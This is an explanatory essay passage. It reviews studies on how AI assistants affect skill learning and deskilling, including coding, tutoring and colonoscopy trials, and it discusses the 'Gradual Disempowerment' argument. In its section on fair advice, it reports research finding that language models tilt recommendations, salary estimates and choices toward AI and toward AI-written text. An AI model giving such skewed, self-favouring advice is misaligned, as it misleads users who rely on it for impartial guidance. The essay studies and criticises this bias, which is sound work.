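Shen and Tamkin, who did this research at Anthropic, recruited 52 software developers to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python programming library that was new to them. The developers had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as possible. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, what pieces of code did and how to find errors.

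The developers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The gap was largest on finding errors, the skill they would need to check an assistant's work. The developers with AI also saved little time, averaging about 23 minutes compared with about 25 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of everyone's screen and sorted the people who used AI into six groups.

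| How they used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started alone, then relied on it more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix one error after another | 31 minutes | 24% |

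People who delegated everything finished about five minutes faster than the average developer without AI. That may have been a good trade for someone who will never use Trio again, but probably not for someone who has to maintain the code for years. The slowest group also learned the least, so its way of using an assistant seems to have had no advantage.

The groups averaged only about four people, and participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or better programmers. The experiment also lasted about an hour, and participants were told to hurry, which probably encouraged delegation. It is good evidence that an assistant can make it harder to learn a new skill, but it can't show how much skill people lose over a year of ordinary work.

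#### Tutors that build skill

Other trials show that the result depends on what the assistant does. Fan reviews experiments by Barcaui, by Contractor and Reyes, and by Bastani, Kumar, Liu and their co-authors, in which people later had to manage without AI.

| Trial | People | Help from AI | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani | About 1,000 school students learning maths | A standard GPT-4 tutor | Exam scores 17% lower |
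| | | The same model, giving hints instead of solutions | No detectable difference |
| Liu | 1,222 | Help with tasks | About 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| Barcaui | 120 | Unrestricted chatbot use while studying | 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Access to an assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Kumar | 968 | Coaching on their own attempts at empathetic conversation | About 0.98 standard deviations better on most measures |

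The most useful comparison is between the two versions of the maths tutor, because both used the same model. The ordinary tutor raised students' scores on practice problems by 48% but left them worse off in the exam. The tutor that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and did no detectable harm. Its developers added only instructions and guardrails, so any provider could offer something similar without training a new model.

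That result should encourage people who think the market can solve this problem. The version that protected learning also helped students more while they were using it, so a provider could have pleased them without sacrificing their later interests. But a maths student has a reason to work through hints, having been told to practise and with an exam coming. An assistant that gives hints would only slow down a caterer who just wants her receipts done.

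How people used the assistants mattered too. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, participants who asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had the assistant write text lost their gains when they could no longer use it. In the trials by Liu and co-authors, the harm was greatest among people who asked for solutions. Like the developers, these people chose how to use the assistant, so the differences in results may partly reflect differences between the people themselves.

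Purpose-built learning systems may teach better than ordinary assistants. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that learners using one such system gained 0.56 standard deviations more than those using a plain assistant, though the sample was small and the confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 1.05. The system's advantage over a model acting as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance. An ordinary assistant told to teach may therefore provide much of the benefit.

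None of this shows what is happening to people's skills in general. The closest Fan's review comes to large-scale evidence is data from a learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve, and their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones. Many other things changed for students in those years, but anyone who looked only at the unsupervised scores would have thought they were learning more.

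### Skills that people already have

The caterer never learned bookkeeping, so these experiments apply to her fairly well. An experienced professional faces a different risk, that of getting worse at something she could already do.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The clinics switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

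The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

But this was not a randomised trial of AI exposure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal differences, other trends or a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. The later group was slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and included more men, which should raise it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

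A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
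|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group was significantly better or worse after having the AI than before. The results don't rule out a small decline among the experienced doctors, but it was probably not as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors are harder to judge because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the practice they had all gained by then could have hidden some loss of skill.

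The two studies used different software and counted different things. The Polish doctors also alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians stopped using it altogether. Perhaps doctors look less carefully on days without AI when they expect to have it again soon, and recover once they know it won't return. Neither study tested this. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review that considers one study on each side, calls the evidence inconsistent, which seems fair.

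Even if the Polish decline is real, the clinics may have been right to adopt AI. *Colorectal Cancer*, another review, cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 20%. Suppose AI would raise these doctors' detection rate from 28.4% to 34.1% when it is on, but the rate falls to 22.4% when it is off. They would then find more adenomas overall than before if AI was on in more than about 51% of examinations. If AI raised detection by only 10%, it would have to be on in more than about 68%. Some studies of routine practice have found smaller benefits than the trials did, so 68% may be more realistic.

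The caterer can apply the same reasoning to her accounts. Losing a skill does little harm if the tool that replaces it is always there, but much more if the tool is sometimes unavailable, becomes too expensive, or can't do the part of the job she needs most. A hospital can plan for this by having its doctors practise without AI and tracking their results, but few people keep such a record of their own skills.

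### Whether assistants give fair advice about AI

If users can't easily estimate their own losses, being able to ask the assistant would help. An impartial adviser would sometimes tell the caterer to learn the job, hire a bookkeeper or use a spreadsheet. Researchers have not tested exactly this, but have found signs that language models favour AI in their advice.

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for advice on investments, careers, fields of study and businesses to start. None of the 100 prompts mentioned AI. The models had to give five ranked recommendations, and 75% of the lists included at least one that involved AI. When AI appeared, it was usually ranked first. It appeared in nearly every list about what to study or what business to start, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments.

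Trabelsi and colleagues do not call this bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. AI may have been a good thing to study in 2026. So they ran two more experiments that compared the models' answers with official records.

In one, the models estimated salaries for 2,004 jobs. Half had AI-related titles, and the researchers matched these with other jobs in the same occupation, industry, state and year. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. The researchers then swapped only the titles in a subset of matched pairs. Giving a job an AI title raised the estimate by about 10%, although the AI jobs in those pairs paid only 2.7% more according to the records.

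These records give only the standard rate for a job, as reported in employers' applications to the US Department of Labor, and some employers may pay more for people with AI skills. The models' answers may therefore reflect information about real salaries that the records leave out.

The other experiment avoids this problem by using the number of degrees and certificates that colleges awarded. The models overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes. All 11 models leaned the same way in both experiments. The effect on the advice users get is the same whatever the cause, but nothing in the results suggests that companies trained the models to promote their own industry. The models could have picked up this tendency from years of excited writing about AI.

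*AI-AI Bias* (2024) found a different kind of favouritism, in which models choosing between two texts preferred the one written by a language model. It also shows that the order of the options can easily distort such tests. When choosing between products, one version of GPT-4 picked the first one 75% of the time, and Llama-3-70b did so 83% of the time. A researcher who always put the AI option first would measure a strong bias towards AI even in a model that chose only by order.

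Neither set of experiments shows whether the caterer should trust advice about her own accounts. Researchers could test this with 100 cases, half describing someone who independent bookkeepers and teachers agree should delegate, and half someone they agree should learn. An unbiased assistant would wrongly recommend delegating about as often as it wrongly recommended learning. The researchers could also present the assistant with the same service from a human bookkeeper, its own maker and a rival, shuffling the names and the order. Trabelsi and colleagues' experiments did not test whether a model favours its own maker, which is the bias with the most direct commercial motive.

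A test like this would be cheap to run on every new model, and a provider that did well would have a reason to advertise the results.

### When everyone delegates

Some critics accept that relying on AI assistants often leaves the individual user better off, but object that it may still leave people worse off collectively.

The best-known version of this argument is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden breakthrough or hostile AI. Governments and companies pay attention to people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems gradually take over that work, governments and companies will need people less and have less reason to listen to them. Ordinary incentives would be enough to cause this, because at each step somebody gains by handing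 one more task to AI.

Choices that benefit each person individually can leave everyone worse off. Suppose a million people each decide whether to delegate something to an assistant. Delegating gives the person who does it a benefit of 20 and causes a total harm of 30, spread evenly over everybody. Her own share of that harm is 0.00003, so she delegates. If everyone does the same, each person gains 20 and loses 30, even though no one has made a mistake and no assistant has given bad advice.

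Something similar can happen on a much smaller scale. Suppose the caterer asks three accountants a difficult tax question and follows the majority. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Now suppose an assistant is right 85% of the time, and all three accountants start passing on its answer. Each accountant is now more accurate, but the majority is right only 85% of the time because all three give the same answer.

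Goldman points out that agreement among human experts adds little support to an opinion if they all got it from the same source. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that thinking for oneself is a good ideal for experts, though a poor one for everyone to follow on every subject. In Hardwig's account, a layperson can sensibly defer because someone further along the chain has looked at the evidence. If everyone in that chain defers to the same few AI models, the layperson's deference is only as reliable as those models.

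#### Replies to the objection

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume, openly or not, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. If a crisis, a technical slowdown or a political backlash interrupted the process, people might have time to notice what they had given up and, if enough of them still had the skills, take some of it back.

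Defenders of assistants can also reply that delegation gives some people more influence. The caterer may never have been able to afford a lawyer, but with an assistant she can read a proposed licensing rule, object by the deadline and find other caterers who want to do the same. In the example of the million people, the loss to society would be smaller than 30, and for some tasks society might even benefit. Nobody has measured this number, and it surely differs between writing invoices and drafting laws.

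One can also accept the objection and still want assistants to serve each user well, because some of the collective loss comes from delegation that was never good for the individual, and good advice would prevent that part. If an assistant applied the test for delegation honestly and counted future skill losses, the caterer would learn her accounts if she needed to know them, and the developers who had to maintain code would learn how it worked. More people would then keep the ability to check what AI systems do.

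Good advice to individuals would not prevent the rest. A perfectly loyal assistant would tell each of the three accountants to use its answer, because each is right more often that way. It could mention the effect on their clients, and some accountants might care, but if only one refused to use the assistant's answers, she would give worse advice than her competitors. Loyalty to users also would not protect a worker whose employer gains by replacing her, because the employer is a user too.

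*Gradual Disempowerment* therefore calls for regulation and international coordination as well as research. In some cases a much smaller rule might be enough. An accountants' professional body could require members to write down their own answer before consulting an assistant, and to show the client both answers. Each accountant would spend more time on the question, and the caterer would again have three independent opinions, along with the assistant's.
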